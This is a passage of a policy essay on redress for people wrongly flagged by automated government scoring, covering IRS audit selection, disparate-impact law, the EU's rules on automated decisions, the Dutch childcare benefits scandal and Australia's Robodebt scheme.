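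A wrongly flagged taxpayer never learns why the IRS chose him. The first letter lists the items under audit and the documents he must send, but not the rule that flagged his return or the score that ranked it. The IRS keeps both secret for fear of helping evaders, as Bryant and Huang (2023) explain in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*. Neither the courts nor freedom of information law would normally force it to tell him. The Dependent Database selects returns without a human reviewer, so perhaps no one at the IRS ever had a reason for picking him.

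A sentence such as "the birth record we checked does not name a father" would help him far more than the score itself, because it would tell him what he has to prove and let him object that the record is incomplete. Someone who invented a child would gain nothing from that sentence, because the audit letter already asks for proof of the relationship.

Without such a notice, the same gap in the record can get him flagged again the next year. Under IRS policy, a taxpayer can ask the agency to consider dropping an audit if it examined the same items in either of the two previous years and did not change the tax. But he has to know about the policy to use it. The agency could instead record what he has proved. He may need to show where his daughter lives each year, but no later audit should make him prove again that she is his daughter.

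### Unequal outcomes without proof of intent

A Black claimant who learned that the IRS audits Black claimants at about three times the rate of others would find it very hard to sue, because a constitutional claim requires proof of intent to discriminate.

Congress has gone further in some fields. Under federal employment and housing laws, a person can win a claim of "disparate impact" by showing that a neutral rule has a much worse effect on one race and that the employer or landlord doesn't need it. In the leading case, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with the work.

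No such law covers tax audits. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but not in a federal agency's own work. The Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that even where Title VI applies, private people cannot sue under it over unequal effects alone. The Anti-Injunction Act blocks most lawsuits that would stop the IRS from assessing or collecting tax, and courts are reluctant to second-guess how an agency spends its enforcement budget.

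The Dependent Database's risk scores from 2001 explicitly differ by sex, so a man selected because of them would not have to prove a hidden motive, and the government would have to justify the distinction with strong reasons. He would therefore have a better constitutional argument than a Black claimant, although the racial gap is much better documented. But he would first have to discover that the scores had affected him, which would be nearly impossible.

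In his April 2025 order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any rule based on disparate impact. He also withdrew earlier presidents' approval of parts of the Title VI regulations, and directed the attorney general to start repealing those parts and to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a statute, so workers and tenants can still sue over disparate impact.

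Taxpayers never had a right to sue, so they did not lose one. They relied instead on the executive branch's own interest in unequal audit outcomes. The Treasury's research on the racial audit gap, Werfel's promises and the monitoring that TIGTA recommended all depended on officials treating an unequal outcome as a problem without proof of intent. An official who does so now has to explain how the work is consistent with the order.

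### European rights on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. People subject to such decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

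In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected an argument that organisations producing scores had been able to make for years, that they decided nothing because somebody else acted on the score. In that case, a lender had refused a German resident a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret.

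In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court relied partly on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog 2023). It also reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because the lender doesn't know how it works and the credit agency, which does, doesn't make the lending decision.

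Tax agencies noticed the ruling at once, because many of them also score people and leave the decision to an official. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government accepted that under the ruling even preparatory steps can count as automated decisions. It is disputed whether this covers a score that only triggers an audit. The state's lawyers advised in March 2024 that it probably could. That October the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, largely disagreed in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It said much depends on how heavily the selection affects the person, and on whether an official carries out a meaningful check before anything with legal consequences happens.

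Two American systems would probably fare differently under that test. When the Dependent Database picks a return before the refund goes out, the taxpayer loses the use of the money for months and no official has looked at the case, so the selection is hard to distinguish from a decision. The model that suggests three issues to an examiner is less likely to count as making a decision, because the examiner can drop them all. A letter asking for receipts after the refund has gone out is an intermediate case.

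The Dutch government told parliament in 2025 that the norms were not yet settled. That August, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax agency in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) to produce a plan by 1 December for testing whether all its selection tools are lawful, including whether they discriminate.

Even after a favourable ruling, a legislature could authorise automated selection if it added safeguards, and the regulation lets states restrict people's right to information for the sake of taxation. Article 22 also concerns individual cases. To challenge patterns across groups, Europeans can rely on the law of indirect discrimination, which doesn't require intent. In D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics showing that Roma children were far more likely to be placed in special schools, and left the government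 to justify the difference, whereas an American court would have asked for evidence of intent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents had data protection rights throughout the years when their tax agency scored them, but those rights were of little use to people who didn't know they were being scored.

The Netherlands helps working parents pay for childcare, covering more than 90 percent of the fees for the poorest families. The tax agency paid the benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether the parents had been entitled to it. After news in 2013 that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded tougher checks. The agency began using a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without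 being told why the scores were high.

The data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the agency had kept records it no longer needed of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, and had used nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The authority called this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the agency €2.75 million in December 2021.

The repayment rules did more damage than the model that selected people for checks. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90 percent, or €10,800, and she pays the other €1,200 herself, but can prove only €1,080 of that. A proportionate correction would count €11,880 of costs and reclaim €108. The agency would have reclaimed the whole €10,800, because it read the law as giving no benefit to a parent who hadn't paid her full share. The Council of State, the highest administrative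 court, upheld this reading until October 2019. The agency also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans.

The Dutch tax authority recovered the debts partly by withholding other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes one mother from whom it reclaimed money for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017. It deducted some of that money from her support for rent, health insurance and children. The district court in The Hague described a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial need.

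In 2014 the tax agency stopped the benefits of about 300 families without assessing them individually, because they used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer in the benefits department, wrote in a 2017 memo that the tax agency had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it. She is now the state secretary in charge of the compensation.

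*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax agency. The government resigned the next month. In 2024, a wider parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy found that the same thing could happen again.

Many victims came to the agency's attention through group investigations like the one in 2014, not through the risk model, so the model's share of the harm is uncertain. Even a fairer model would have flagged some people, who would then have faced the same system that took back €10,800 over a missing €120.

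### Compensating Dutch parents

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. The procedure began with a quick first test, then a full review of the file. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to members of parliament, describes progress after five years.

| Dutch compensation at the end of 2025 | |
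|---|---|
| Parents with a decision after full review | Almost 70,000 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 |
| Rejected in the first test, recognised in the full review (March 2026) | 14,805 |
| Average payment after full review | About €40,400 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Times a court set the agency a deadline for a decision | 17,937 |
| Times it missed that deadline | 14,083 |
| Total spending | €6.9 billion |
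| Expected spending by the end | Up to €11.6 billion |

About a third of the parents whom the government now recognises failed the first test. About €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion went on basic compensation. The rest covers items such as clearing parents' debts, further damages, other help for families and administration.

Courts ordered the agency to pay penalties for late decisions, but it still missed nearly four in five of the deadlines they set. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. An organisation that lacks the staff to decide on time will pay the penalty and still be late. That July, Palmen conceded in a letter to parliament that the compensation system had not complied with the law (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

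The slowest part is compensation for harm beyond the basic payment, such as a lost home or lost income. The ministry said the committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish them. The government has moved parents to two quicker routes, an online desk and a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, a member of the royal family. The foundation works from each parent's own account of what happened. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000.

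According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation settles about 300 cases a month but needs to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. It had about 7,250 open requests in the summer, and at the current rate these alone would take until the middle of 2028. The online desk can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast, but four in five parents choose the foundation, which is understandable because the desk belongs to the state that wronged them.

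The government may also have paid many people who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources put the number at 20,000 or more. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that this delayed help for the real victims.

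The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the agency stopped because they had not answered its requests for documents. Reviewers often could not show that the agency had sent those requests, and this could lead them to recognise the parents as victims. Palmen calls the report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that postal records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether the parent replied or how, and that a missing reply was never a sufficient ground by itself. Nobody can say whether the figure is right without repeating every full review, which she refuses to do because it would frighten parents and delay the rest. The dispute shows that an agency without reliable records of its own letters cannot defend its correct decisions or quickly identify its wrong ones.

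Compensation also cannot undo every harm. The state removed some victims' children from their homes, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of those cases would not go ahead for now. In November 2026 the court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of the mother whose debts had snowballed, because the agency should have considered their interests too. The judges called the case exceptional and said it would not make the state liable to every victim's children. They had not yet set an amount, nineteen years after the first disputed benefit year.

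### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a bad formula rather than a prediction. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the tax office's yearly income figures for people on benefits with the income they had reported every two weeks. Where the two didn't match, software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed a benefit of A$500 for each of the 13 fortnights without work. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that she was due only A$50 a fortnight and bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

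She then had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The law required the government to establish a debt before collecting it, and lawyers had advised officials in 2014 that averaging was legally doubtful. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

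A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It had heard from the mothers of young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Australia repaid people much faster than the Netherlands did. Every false debt came from the same calculation, so the government could find the affected people in its own records. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million without asking anyone to apply. Compensation for the distress took longer. A class action settled in 2020 for A$112 million, about A$260 for each person wrongly billed. In September 2025, after the royal commission had revealed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

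### What redress needs

The table lists five conditions, based on what was missing in these failures, and what they could mean for a mail audit of an EITC claim.

| Condition | What went wrong without it | For an EITC claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the reason | Dutch parents could not dispute a score they had never heard of | The letter names the record that didn't match |
| A person able to reverse the result | Dutch staff checked high scores without knowing what lay behind them | A named examiner can accept the claim and clear the flag |
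| No loss of money while the case is open | Dutch families lost other benefits to debts they disputed | The IRS releases the refund after a set time unless it has found a specific problem |
| Correction for everyone affected | Australia fixed a shared fault in bulk, while the Dutch judged family by family | The IRS reopens all denials that rest on the same faulty record |
| A budget | Dutch courts set deadlines that the agency lacked the capacity to meet | Staff and money for corrections exist before launch |

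The IRS partly meets some of these conditions. Appeals officers can reverse a result, but only for people who reach the appeals stage. The National Taxpayer Advocate can order the agency to speed up or halt an action that causes hardship, but cannot decide how much tax somebody owes. The ordinary process does not lead the agency to look for other people hurt by the same fault.

Correcting only the cases people appeal can leave most errors in place. Suppose the IRS finds that one faulty record led to 10,000 audits, all of which ended with a credit being denied. If 500 of those people appeal and 400 win, the agency has corrected 400 mistakes. If 30 percent of the 9,500 who didn't appeal were also eligible, 2,850 people are still owed about $3,500 each, or about $10 million in total. Reviewing all 9,500 cases would cost about $5.4 million at $564 each, the full cost of an average mail audit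 in Boning and colleagues' study.

The agency also has to correct its training data when a denial is reversed. If the case is still recorded as a taxpayer error, it trains the model to flag similar people again. This adds to what Bryant and Huang call a "doom loop" of audits falling on the people least able to get through them.

### Cost and evasion

The most obvious objection is that the IRS doesn't have the staff for all this. Employees who reopen old denials have less time for new audits. If redress were funded from the same budget, managers would have good reason to look less hard for mistakes.

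That is an argument for a separate budget, and also for starting early, because errors cost more to correct the longer they are left. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, the Dutch bill is heading for €12 billion. In 2017, when Palmen wrote her memo, the question was how to compensate about 300 families.

The objection about evasion is stronger for frozen refunds. If the IRS paid first and audited later, some people who had invented children or wages would spend the money, and the agency would recover little of it. Its mail audits of EITC claims in fiscal 2017 stopped more than $1 billion in payments. Even if a quarter of that was owed to the claimants, paying everyone up front could lose several hundred million dollars a year.

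A partial rule would lose less money: the IRS could release refunds only to people who answer its letters and whose employers have confirmed their wages. Fewer than half of the flagged wage earners whom Guyton, Leibel and colleagues studied had confirmed wages, so this rule would still hold the refunds most likely to be based on invented wages. It would also leave out eligible people who have informal jobs or whose address is wrong. A time limit on holds would help them more.

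Generous compensation can also attract false claims, as the Dutch government may have found. A flat €30,000 is worth claiming even for a parent who lost €500, so officials had to examine almost 70,000 applicants one by one, while the real victims waited in the same queue. Australia avoided this problem by refunding each person the amount that the government's own records showed it had taken. An agency can make such refunds at once, without an application, and keep the slower individual review for people who lost more than money.
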